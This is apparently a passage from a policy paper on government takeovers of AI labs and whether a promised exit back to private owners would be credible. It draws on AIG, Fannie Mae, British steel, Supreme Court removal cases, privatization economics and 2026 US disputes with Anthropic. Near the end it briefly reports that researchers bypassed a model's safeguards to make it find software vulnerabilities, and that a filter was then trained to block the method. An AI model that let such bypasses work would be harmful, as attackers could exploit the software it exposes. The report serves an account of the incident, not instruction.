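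Later changes let the companies keep their profits but increased the Treasury's claim on them in return. According to Fannie Mae's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's net worth was $116.5 billion at the end of June 2026. The Treasury's stock gave it a claim of $234.2 billion, which must be paid before other shareholders receive anything. Whenever the company's net worth rises, the Treasury's claim rises by the same amount a quarter later, so profits do not close the gap of about $118 billion. The Treasury can also buy 79.9 percent of the common stock for almost nothing.

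The directors owe their duties only to FHFA, and since March 2025 the head of FHFA has also chaired the board. By contrast, the AIG agreement kept recent officials of the New York Fed and the Treasury off the insurer's board.

Fannie Mae was still in conservatorship in the fall of 2026. Its capital was negative $30 billion at the end of September by its regulator's main measure, which excludes the Treasury's stock (Liezel Once, 2026, *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year*). In Columbia Business School's *17 years after financial crisis can Fannie Mae ever truly go private*, two speakers say that an exit would need several years of coordination between the Treasury and FHFA, and that the debate has shifted to how the government might profit from its stake.

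The investor Bill Ackman, whose firm says it owns about 10 percent of both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, wants the president to release them from government control by executive order. He argues that control gives the government "godlike powers" over mortgages, which a president from the other party could use. A government might likewise give up an AI firm to keep it away from its opponents, but only if it expected to lose power soon and trusted the private owners more than its opponents. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Bill Ackman Says Trump Could Do "The Greatest Real Estate Deal"*, reported that no plan to release the two companies existed in early November. Ackman said the Treasury secretary had told him the matter needed resolving in 2027 or 2028. Less than two weeks later, Pascus (2026), in *How the push to privatization fell apart*, wrote that the effort had dissipated.

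| Company | Who held or ran it | Government control or holding | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Three trustees, then the Treasury | 2008 to 2012 | Gain |
| Lloyds | UKFI | 2009 to 2017 | Small gain |
| RBS/NatWest | UKFI, then its successor | 2008 to 2025 | Loss of about £10.5 billion |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | FHFA, as conservator | Since 2008 | Large payments to the Treasury |

The government has kept control longest where control earned it the most money. Four cases cannot show that money was the reason, because mortgages are also politically sensitive and officials fear that a change could raise interest rates. But an AI lab could be profitable, politically sensitive and useful to the military, and its trustees would then face a government with all three reasons to keep control.

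### The president's power to fire

Independent trustees need protection from dismissal, but American law now makes it hard for Congress to provide. For most of the past century, Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, over policy differences. The Court held that Congress could bar the president from removing commissioners without a cause such as neglect of duty. It reasoned that the commission's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive branch's.

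The Court began to seriously weaken this protection in 2020, when it ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* that the president could fire the single director of a consumer finance agency at will. The ruling left an exception for members of multi-expert boards that lack substantial executive power.

A year later, *Collins v. Yellen* extended the ruling to the director of FHFA. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders had sued to undo the profit sweep. The Court rejected their main argument because the law let the agency put the public's interests first, but it agreed that the president could remove the director at will. Within hours, President Biden used that power to fire the director, Mark Calabria, who had made it a central goal to end the conservatorship and return the companies to private control.

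On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court voted six to three to overrule what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, another trade commissioner whom a president had fired. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. The three dissenters objected that the Constitution has no specific provision on removal and that the decision upset more than a century of practice.

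On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". Congress might try to use that exception by letting the Fed appoint the trustees of an AI firm, as the New York Fed did for AIG. But the exception rests on the history of central banking, which has little to do with choosing who controls an AI lab. The trustees would not be governors either, and the Court left open whether the president can directly fire officials appointed by an agency head.

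### Whether a private trust escapes

*Slaughter* concerned a federal agency, and no court has applied it to a private trust that votes a government's shares. The Court said an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties, for example by issuing regulations or suing companies. A trustee who votes for a new director, by contrast, does what any large shareholder can do. Chief Justice John Roberts also acknowledged that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

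*Collins* points the other way. The Court held that FHFA did executive work as a conservator, because it was carrying out a special statute that let it put the public's interests ahead of the company's. A lawyer defending FHFA's independence had argued that a conservator steps into the company's place and acts as a private party, but the Court rejected this. Calling a trust "private" in its founding document would not be enough to make it private either. In 1995 the Court treated the railroad company Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes, even though the law creating it said it was not a government agency.

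A trust for an AI firm would therefore be most likely to keep the president from firing its trustees if it looked like an ordinary private trust. A contract with the owners would create it, the owners would help choose the trustees, and the trustees would have only the rights of shareholders. If Congress instead created a board to protect the nation from dangerous AI and let the president appoint its members, a court would very probably let the president fire them. But to best judge whether an AI system was still dangerous, trustees might need powers that would make them easier to fire.

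Congress can make the trustees' decisions harder for a president to control without protecting the trustees from being fired. The Congressional Research Service mentions two kinds of rules that the Court has never questioned, which require a minimum number of board members to be present or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. For a takeover, the law could end the government's voting rights on a set date unless five of seven trustees agreed to extend them. A president who fired four trustees would leave too few to approve an extension, so control would end on that date. The president could still replace them with loyal people, but if the Senate had to confirm each one, confirmation would take time and could fail. Such a rule would do little against a president whose party controlled the Senate.

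### Senator Sanders's commission

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced his bill on June 18, 2026, eleven days before the ruling in *Slaughter*. The bill's one-time tax would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, and a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. Critics regard the tax as an unconstitutional taking.

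The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would include a chair, a vice chair, and members for labor, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Those duties do not include preparing the companies for a return to private ownership.

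Half the votes would let the commission block a merger, which in Delaware normally needs a majority of all the voting shares. The commission could usually elect a board by itself too, because some shareholders never vote, but it could not be certain of doing so. It could use these powers at every leading American developer at the same time, so its decisions could affect the whole industry, unlike those of AIG's trustees.

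The bill sets no date for the fund to give up its stock. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell the stock at all, so even commissioners who wanted to sell would need a new law, which the president could veto.

Supporters see permanent public ownership as the purpose of the bill. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should permanently own part of the companies, as Alaskans share in their state's oil wealth. Ownership would also give people "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI, such as those that destroy jobs. On this view, selling the public's stake would hand those decisions back to a few billionaires just as AI was becoming more powerful. Supporters would therefore have no reason to want a believable promise to sell, nor would a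 company's private owners have reason to expect one.

The fund's promised payments might create some pressure to sell its shares. Sanders's office estimates the fund's initial value at $7 trillion and wants to pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 per person. Since the fund could not sell stock, Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. The fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in dividends to all their shareholders. Sanders acknowledges that many of the companies are not profitable. A later Congress that had promised voters $1,000 each might find it easier to let the fund sell some shares than to stop the payments.

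Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that a government cannot stay neutral toward AI companies it also regulates, taxes, investigates and buys from (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). The commission is meant to separate those roles somewhat, but after *Slaughter* it may not be able to. A court could well decide that commissioners who vote shares to promote goals set by Congress are carrying out a law, as FHFA was, and that the president may fire them. The president would still have to choose replacements from Congress's list and get the Senate to confirm them. In the meantime, the remaining commissioners would know that they could be fired for voting against the president's wishes.

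A commission that the president can fire is a problem for the bill's supporters as much as for the owners. The supporters want the public to control AI companies, but such a commission might give much of that control to one person, with no end date.

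## Whether private investors would believe the promise

An escrow agent or a trustee matters most on the exit date, but investors and employees decide much earlier whether to stay with an AI firm. If they expect the government to keep the firm, many will stop investing or leave, and there will be less to hand back. Nobody has seen this happen at an AI lab. The evidence comes from past sales of state companies, especially British steelmakers, and from the share prices of companies in which the US government has recently bought stakes.

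### How doubt can prove itself right

AI labs constantly need new money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026. Amazon promised $50 billion of that but paid only $15 billion at first, with the rest due when certain conditions were met. An investor who still owes money on terms like these would have a strong reason to withhold it after a government takeover.

Suppose a lab under government control needs $50 billion a year. If private investors provide it, the lab keeps up with its rivals, and the chance that the government gives up control on time is 80 percent. If they refuse, the government has to pay. Officials can then say that the lab would collapse without public money, or that taxpayers should get their money back first, and the chance that the government gives up control on time falls to 30 percent.

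Suppose also that investors will put in money only if they think the chance of exit is at least 60 percent. If each expects the others to invest, they all do, and if each expects the others to refuse, nobody invests. Either way, their expectations turn out to be justified, so the same written promise can succeed or fail depending on what investors expect of one another. The chance of exit depends partly on what investors believe, whereas it was fixed in the earlier example, where the owner's claim was worth 76 out of a possible 100.

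A government may be glad to get rid of a failing lab, which would make its promise to give up control easier to believe. But someone has to take the lab over, and perhaps nobody will want one that has lost its backers and its best engineers. The engineers would probably leave first, since they can accept another job within weeks, while a large investor has to find a buyer for its shares.

### When the money is already spent

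In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what he called the obsolescing bargain between governments and foreign companies that invest in projects such as mines and oil fields. A government that has copper but cannot mine it will offer a foreign company generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it, so the government no longer needs to be generous.

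The mine is another case of time inconsistency. Suppose it costs $100 million to dig and then earns $15 million a year. Before digging, the company will insist on keeping at least $10 million a year, because it could earn that much elsewhere. Once the mine is dug, the company is better off running it for $1 million a year than walking away, so the government can take the other $14 million.

Some of an AI lab's assets are like the mine, because the owners cannot move a data center and have already paid to train the current model. But that model will be out of date within months, and a government that wants the next one needs more money, more chips and the people who know how to build it. Investors who can refuse to fund it therefore have leverage over the government that the mining company has lost.

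That hold has limits. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so Congress could replace OpenAI's $122 billion with less than 2 percent of the budget, and it might do so if it were frightened. The government might also decide that the current model is good enough for its purposes. And if AI systems come to do most of a lab's research, the threat that engineers will leave will matter less, so investors would lose influence over the lab as it became more valuable.

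### Selling slowly and keeping a stake

Governments that sell state companies have to persuade buyers that they will not interfere later. In *Credible Privatization*, Perotti (1995) asks why governments tend to transfer ownership very gradually, even when they give up control, if private owners usually run companies better. Perotti's answer is that a government with no plans to interfere can show this by keeping a passive stake, because it will then share any loss that interference causes.

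Suppose a company is worth 100 if the government leaves it alone and 60 if the government later makes it serve political ends, and that interfering this way is worth 15 to the politicians in charge. A government that has sold every share gains 15 by interfering and loses nothing. If it kept 30 percent of the shares, it would lose 12 on them and still come out ahead. If it kept 40 percent, it would lose 16, so it would do better to leave the company alone.

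A large government stake can make it harder to hand over control. Perotti finds that the government may then have to sell its shares cheaply to convince buyers that it won't interfere. A government that plans to interfere benefits less from a low price, because it gives up money now and cannot expect to recover it by selling its remaining shares at a good price later.

For an AI firm, the passive stake has two weaknesses. First, it only deters a government that cares about the money. If a crisis raises the value of interfering from 15 to 50, even a government that owns the whole company will interfere, because it loses only 40. Second, the protection shrinks as the government sells its shares. Once it has sold them all, it would lose no money by interfering, so the promise to stay out has to rest on something else.

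Another theory of how governments earn trust seems to imply the opposite. *Promises, Promises* (1989) considers a public that cannot tell a sincere reformer from a government that pretends to reform to get foreign aid. The sincere government may have to reform much further than it would otherwise want to, because a pretender would not go that far. A government could follow both theories by giving up control quickly and ownership slowly. It could hand over all its votes in an AI lab on the first day, keep non-voting shares, and sell those over several years.

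Many governments have kept control of companies after privatizing them. Bortolotti and Faccio (2008), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, found that at the end of 2000, after the largest wave of privatization in history, governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still controlled 62.4 percent of the companies they had privatized. Governments in civil law countries tended to keep large holdings, while those in common law countries typically used golden shares. An investor who sees a government keep 30 percent of an AI lab therefore cannot easily tell whether the government is showing good faith or is reluctant to give up control.

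### Giving voters a reason to object

Biais and Perotti (2002), in *Machiavellian Privatization*, suggest that voters who own shares could protect a company after the last sale. In their model, middle-income voters start out in favor of policies that take from shareholders. A government that wants its sale to last can get these voters to own enough shares that they turn against parties whose policies would lower the shares' value. To get them to buy enough, it often has to sell the shares cheaply and ration them, and in the extreme case give them away.

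Suppose that a voter would gain $500 if the government took an AI lab back, perhaps through lower taxes, and that the takeover would cut the value of the lab's shares by 40 percent. A voter with $1,000 of shares would lose $400 on them and still favor the takeover. A voter with more than $1,250 of shares would lose more than $500 and oppose it. Giving $1,250 of shares to half of all American adults would take about $165 billion in shares, or roughly a fifth of OpenAI at its mid-2026 valuation.

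This conflicts with an escrow, which would return the shares to the original owners. They have the best claim to the firm, but they are too few to decide an election. They could improve their chances of keeping the firm by selling or giving a fifth of it to the public soon after getting it back.

Governments do sell shares cheaply. In *Share issue privatizations as financial means to political and economic ends*, Jones, Megginson and colleagues (1999) studied 630 public share offerings from 59 countries between 1977 and 1997, worth over $446 billion in total. The governments consistently set prices too low, favored domestic investors, and restricted who could control the companies. In a government's first offering of a company, the price rose 34 percent on average by the end of the first day, though the median rise was 12 percent. In later offerings, the average rise was 9 percent.

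The smaller discounts in later offerings would fit with investors coming to trust governments over time. But they could also arise because a company has no market price before its first offering, and private companies also tend to sell their first shares too cheaply. Jones and colleagues attribute the pricing to political and economic aims in general, so their results fit both of Perotti's theories but don't show that either is right.

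### British steel, 1951 to 1967

The British government nationalized the steel industry, sold companies back to private investors, and nationalized the industry again within 16 years. A Labour government nationalized 94 steel companies on February 15, 1951, leaving them intact, with their own boards, under a new state corporation. The Conservatives won the election that autumn after promising to reverse the takeover, and in May 1953 Parliament passed a law that set up an agency to sell the companies. The law also created a board to supervise the industry, so the government kept some control.

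Labour said openly that it would take the companies back. The agency sold them anyway, but slowly. According to The National Archives' *Records of the Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain*, the agency had sold companies accounting for about half of the nationalized industry's activities by November 1954 and five-sixths of the companies by July 1957. In November 1963 it still owned one, Richard Thomas and Baldwins.

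The first sale went well. The state had paid about £21 million in 1951 for United Steel, the country's largest producer. The agency sold it in late 1953 for about £23 million, though a Labour critic thought other costs might turn this apparent profit into a loss. The shares offered a prospective yield of 7⅓ percent, within the range for comparable industrial companies. In Hansard (1953), the official record of parliamentary debates, the Conservative member Gerald Nabarro said that 52,000 applicants had asked for about three times as many shares as were on offer. The shares then slipped slightly below the offer price.

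The agency had given small investors preference, as Biais and Perotti would later recommend, but the same debate suggests that many soon sold their shares. Labour's John Hynd, citing the Financial Times, said that big financiers had bought up large numbers of small holdings as soon as trading began. Voters who sell for a quick profit on the first day have no financial reason to oppose a later takeover.

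Later sales were harder. In February 1954 the opposition called the Lancashire Steel offer a failure, which a minister denied, according to Hansard (1954). In March 1957 the agency offered 40 million shares in the Steel Company of Wales at £1 each. Custos (1957), in The Spectator's *Company Notes* column, called it the largest share issue the City of London had ever seen and "probably the most unpopular". According to Hansard (1957), investors applied for 45.7 million shares, enough to sell them all but far below the threefold demand for United Steel.

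George Strauss, who had been the minister in charge of nationalizing steel, used that sale to argue against further sales. In Hansard (1957) he said the industry would probably return to public ownership soon, and complained that the offer had cost the public £1.2 million. Opponents of an exit can lower the share price just by threatening to take the company back, and then object that the government is selling too cheaply. A politician who wanted to keep an AI lab in public hands could do the same.

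The Labour politician Aneurin Bevan caused a small fall in steel shares when he said that his party would take steel back "in a fashion that makes it stay in public ownership". Shares in the Steel Company of Wales lost all their gains since the sale, The Spectator's *Company Notes* reported, and those of South Durham, another steelmaker, slipped from just above their issue price of 27 shillings and sixpence to 27 shillings.

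The threat may have done more harm to new investment. In January, The Spectator (1958) reported that the threat was making capital harder to raise, that Consett Iron would go ahead with only part of its development program, and that political risk had pushed steel yields to "absurdly high" levels. The chairman of the Steel Company of Wales asked the parties for a five-to-seven-year truce on nationalization. Steel bosses had a reason to blame Labour for their problems, but Consett was also giving up investment it had planned.

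Even so, buyers did well for a while. A minister gave these figures in Hansard (1959):

| Company | What the agency received for the ordinary shares | Market value in March 1959 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewarts and Lloyds | £17.5 million | £27.5 million | 57% |
| Steel Company of Wales | £40 million | £46.5 million | 16% |
| Colvilles | £13 million | £14.6 million | 12.5% |

British shares in general also rose in those years, so the table does not prove that the agency sold too cheaply.

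The state also kept money in the companies it had sold. In 1959 its remaining investments had a book value of £142 million, but none were ordinary shares. They were a weaker form of the passive stake that Perotti describes, because a lender or preference shareholder gets a fixed payment and loses money only if a company does very badly. Investors could learn little from them about the government's intentions. In 1961 the agency put much of what was left on the market, with a face value of £105 million, according to Hansard (1961).

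Labour returned to power in 1964 and announced the next year that it would nationalize steel again. Under a 1967 law it took over 13 private companies, adding them to Richard Thomas and Baldwins, which the state had never managed to sell. The Conservatives had kept their promise to leave the industry while in office, but they had no way to make Labour keep it. British ministers took control of a steel plant again in 2025.

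### What the steel investors got back

In the second takeover, the government compensated shareholders with £678 million of stock, including £110 million for securities that its own agency still held, according to Hansard (1970). In Hansard (1967), a critic compared the roughly £580 million on offer with a government statement that the investment in the industry was worth £1.4 billion. The minister called the terms "on the generous side of fair and just". The critic's two figures measure different things, since investors may value a steelworks at much less than it cost to build.

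When the government published its terms in 1965, steel share prices moved sharply, and some Labour members thought the terms too generous. The Spectator's *Investment Notes* pointed out that many people who had bought years earlier, at higher prices, would still lose. Those who had bought United Steel in 1953 had also received more than 13 years of dividends. If the dividends had stayed at 7⅓ percent of the purchase price, their total would have roughly equalled that price.

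For at least some of the securities, the 1967 law based compensation on average market prices over about five years. But the threat of a takeover can lower the market price, and therefore the compensation too. Suppose a company is worth 100 if the government never takes it back. Investors think there is an 80 percent chance that the government will, and they expect to get 10 percent less than the market price if it does.

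Suppose shares would be worth 100 without a takeover, and investors see an 80% chance that the government will take over the company and pay them 90% of the market price. The shares would trade at about 71, and compensation would be about 64. The price falls this far because a lower price reduces the compensation, which lowers the price again. At a price of 92 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 90), for example, compensation would be only about 83, so investors would not pay 92. If they expected compensation at the full market price, there would be no discount. A contract with the owners of an AI lab could avoid this spiral by basing compensation on a valuation from before anyone threatened a takeover.

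### What American share prices show

The US government has bought stakes in dozens of companies since 2025, and investors have mostly welcomed it. An early Cato Institute tally of about a dozen direct stakes and the golden share in U.S. Steel found that share prices jumped after every announcement. *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (Rami and Griffin, 2026) reported in late August that Intel's shares had risen more than 300 percent in a year. Shares in MP Materials rose more than 150 percent within five weeks of the government's investment.

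Many of the gains did not last. Trilogy Metals, a mineral exploration company, rose from $2.09 to $10.60 a share within days of its deal but had fallen to $3.62 by late August. MP Materials had lost nearly 27 percent since its initial rise, and Intel 37 percent since its peak in June. Lincicome (2026) adds in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* that several of the other companies were trading in early August below the price the government had paid.

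The higher prices show investors believed in the government's support, but not whether they expected the government to leave. One strategist told Rami and Griffin that such a company now has "a customer and a spokesperson in the government". Lincicome cites an estimate that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less if its shares had only kept pace with the semiconductor industry. He accepts that part of the difference comes from the chief executive's turnaround plan, but thinks much of it is a political premium.

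An investor who paid for that premium would lose it if the government left. Lincicome therefore thinks the government is unlikely to sell, since private investors would abandon the companies too. If a share is worth $60 on its own and $80 with federal backing, the government cannot collect the extra $20 by selling, because announcing the sale would wipe it out. The owners of an AI lab under government control, by contrast, would be waiting for the government to leave, and a high share price during the takeover might only mean that the lab had won more federal contracts.

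In August, Rami and Griffin collected warnings that this support might end. Analysts expected a Democratic House or Senate to hold hearings and call executives to testify. An Intel shareholder had also sued the company's board and the Commerce Department to undo the deal, arguing that the CHIPS Act did not let the department demand shares in return for a grant. A ruling against the government could cast doubt on its stakes in other chip and quantum computing companies. The Commerce Department has asked the court to dismiss the case.

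These fears show that investors doubt whether one administration's commitments will survive the next election, even commitments to help a company. The fall in Intel's share price can't be used to measure how strong that doubt is, because it also reflected worries about the AI boom. A more direct measure of whether investors believe in an exit would be the price of a claim that paid out only if the government gave up control of an AI lab by a set date. No such claim exists, but owners whose shares were in escrow could create something close to it by trading their right to get the shares back.

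### Bostrom's plan for shareholders everywhere

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, which he proposed in 2025, depends heavily on investors' trust. Private companies would build AGI, and people, funds and governments anywhere in the world could buy shares in them. Foreign shareholders would get a share of the profits and some votes, so their governments might feel less need to race against the American companies or sabotage them. If the American government later took the companies over, foreign shareholders could lose both their profits and their votes.

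Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be easier to expropriate than defense contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in important political districts. An AGI company might make enormous profits and become central to national security while employing few people for its size. Voters might also blame it for the loss of their jobs.

Public promises from officials are the weakest of the protections Bostrom lists. A company could also put its intellectual property in foreign holding companies, or keep data centers and model weights abroad, so that a government seizing everything at home would not get the whole company. Several foreign countries could hold cryptographic keys and use them to send regular messages to the American data centers, which would stop working if too few messages arrived. Bostrom also hopes that wealthy and powerful shareholders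 would oppose a takeover, which resembles Biais and Perotti's idea but relies on elites instead of ordinary voters.

Most of these measures make a takeover less useful, so they would protect owners before a first takeover and again after an exit. But a government worried about dangerous AI would be unlikely to let a lab send its best model's weights abroad. Foreign switches in American data centers might look like a national security threat, and a government might take over a lab to remove them. The measures would also be hard to restore once officials had controlled the lab for a few years and learned how everything worked.

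*Open global investment comparisons and criticisms* describes the objection that the open global investment model assumes strong property rights and no nationalization, conditions that don't hold everywhere. China, for example, limits foreign investment and has a lot of control over its companies. Bostrom replies that people should compare the model with realistic alternatives, such as a government AGI project or no plan at all. That is a reasonable defense of the model as a whole, but it gives shareholders no more reason to believe that the government will stay out.

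### Whether a low enough price brings investors back

The case of British steel supports the view that investors will return if the price is low enough, whether or not they believe the government's promise. People bought shares in companies that the opposition had vowed to renationalize, and some of them made good money. On this view, the devices in an exit agreement only raise the price that the seller gets.

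How much the price has to fall depends on when the company will earn its money. Suppose investors want a 10 percent annual return from a safe company, but this company has a 5 percent chance each year of a takeover that would cost them half their investment. They will want about 2.5 percentage points more. The table shows how this changes the value of three companies that would each be worth 100 without the risk.

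| Company | Profit paid out next year | Growth in profit per year | Value with takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mill | 10 | 0% | 80 |
| Growing company | 5 | 5% | 67 |
| AI lab | 2 | 8% | 44 |

The steel mill pays its owners back quickly, so a takeover in 15 years would do them limited harm. Nearly all of the AI lab's value lies in later profits, which a takeover would put at risk, so the same doubt about the government costs the lab's owners far more.

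A low price also works better for selling existing shares than for raising new money. When the British agency sold a steelworks at a discount, the plant already existed and the state bore the loss. Consett Iron had to find money for a plant that didn't exist yet, and it built less. An AI lab worth 100 that needs to raise 20 has to give new investors 17 percent of the company. If doubts about the government have cut its value to 44, it has to give them 31 percent, and the existing owners might prefer to train a smaller model.

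The government could get around some of this by guaranteeing new money separately. It might promise to buy out anyone who invested during the takeover, for what they paid plus interest, if it stays past the exit date. With $50 billion of new money a year over a three-year takeover, that would add at least $150 billion to the cost of staying. The guarantee would probably keep the lab funded. But investors who had it would have little reason to care whether the government left, so their investment would no longer be evidence that they believed it would leave.

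## What a renewed crisis does to a promise of exit

Investors who doubt that a government will give up an AI firm for good mostly worry about the next emergency. The government may refuse to leave if an emergency comes before the exit date, or take the firm back if one comes afterwards. If a serious AI crisis has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year, there is a 27 percent chance of at least one during a three-year takeover and a 65 percent chance of at least one in the ten years after the exit.

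The owners are somewhat safer from a new crisis just after the government leaves than just before. Before the exit date, the government is already in charge. Its directors sit on the board and its guards control the data centers, so it needs only an extension to stay. In the earlier voting example, the default stopped mattering once a new danger made most of Congress want nearly full control. After an exit, the government has to find legal authority, remove the owners' directors and get hold of the newest model, all in public.

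How much a promise of exit protects AI firms in a renewed crisis depends on the emergency laws. A promise to leave by a set date is weak evidence that the government will stay out, because the laws that let a president direct companies usually outlast any single takeover. The Defense Production Act, for example, has been renewed more than 50 times.

A promise not to retake control needs its own terms. Congress could exempt a firm returned to its owners from emergency orders for a few years, but few legislators would want a leading AI lab to be the one company the president can't give orders to in an emergency. A contract that makes the government pay the owners a set sum if it retakes control within ten years seems more realistic. The government could still step in during a grave crisis, and the owners would have some protection.

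### A seizure that the courts stopped

President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 is the best-known case in which American courts made a president give back private companies during a war. His commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The government argued that a strike would endanger soldiers in Korea, and that the Constitution let the president seize the mills without a statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against the government, six to three. The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

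Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, noted that in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action conflicts with the will of Congress.

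An exit law for AI firms could expressly bar the government from retaking a firm without a new act of Congress. A president who retook one anyway would be in the weakest position that Justice Jackson described in Youngstown, and the owners might get a court order within weeks returning the firm. If the law only set an exit date, a president who retook a firm two years later could argue that Congress had said nothing about a second takeover.

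*Youngstown* helps much less if the president can cite a statute. Black noted that two laws, the Defense Production Act and the Selective Service Act, already let the president take property under certain conditions, and that the government admitted it had not met them. The requisition power in the Defense Production Act expired in 1953, but the Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain military orders. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, so a court would have to decide whether it covers a company that trains AI models. A president who wanted a lab back could still argue that a statute authorized the takeover, which Truman could not.

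### A contract that an emergency delayed

A crisis before the exit date raises a different legal problem, because the government might ask only for more time. The Supreme Court allowed such a delay in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). The Blaisdells had failed to pay the mortgage on a house in Minneapolis, and the lender bought it at a foreclosure sale in 1932 for about $3,700. The couple had one year to buy it back. In April 1933, as farmers and homeowners across Minnesota were losing their property, the state passed a law that let courts extend this period. A court gave the Blaisdells until May 1935, provided they paid $40 a month.

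The lender argued that the law impaired its contract, which the Constitution forbids states to do. The Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "emergency does not create power" but may be the occasion for using a power that already exists. He relied on the fact that the law addressed a real emergency, protected the public and not just a favored group, left the debt intact, made the borrower pay for the delay, and would soon expire. Courts could also examine whether the emergency still existed.

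A government that wanted to stay in an AI firm could copy these features. It could pass a law that postponed the return of all shares by 18 months, pay the owners a monthly fee, and let them ask a judge to decide whether the danger had passed. Such a law would look far more reasonable than confiscation, so the owners would find it harder to win public sympathy, and they would have reason to fear a second postponement.

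*Blaisdell* supports the government less than it first appears to. Minnesota was not a party to the mortgage, while a government that delays its own exit is excusing itself from its own promise. In 1977 the Court said it would defer less to a state that impairs its own contract, because the state's interest is at stake. The Contract Clause, which *Blaisdell* interpreted, also binds only states. For a federal takeover, the owners would rely on *Winstar*, where the government was liable for breaking its promise, but only for money damages.

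### Two AI models withdrawn for 19 days

In 2026 the US government twice used powers of this sort against Anthropic without owning any of its shares. Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defending computer systems. On June 12 the government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

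The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce doesn't publish the letters, and it had never sent one this broad.

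The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that a bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

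The government was concerned about a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. On June 26 Commerce let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

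This was a small takeover followed by an exit, because for 19 days the government decided whether a company could sell its best product. The government gave up that control quickly, even though there was no end date, trust or escrow. Its concern was narrow and the company could fix it, and hundreds of millions of people had lost a product they used. If the government had feared the model's basic abilities, there would have been no such fix to wait for.

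Commerce lifted the controls but did not give up its claim that it can impose them, so it could send another letter, and the next company would face the same threat. The government also gained more access than it had before. Anthropic committed to giving officials earlier access to important new models, assigning staff to work with government testers and providing significant computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic did not present it as a condition of getting the models back, but a lab that wants to avoid another letter has an obvious reason to offer this kind of help.

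### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The other dispute began over a contract with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. In the fall of 2025, the department wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide the model without restrictions.

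Hegseth's two threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. Both would punish or override a private owner for setting terms. Anthropic publicly refused the day before the deadline. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline passed, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon designated the company under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts.

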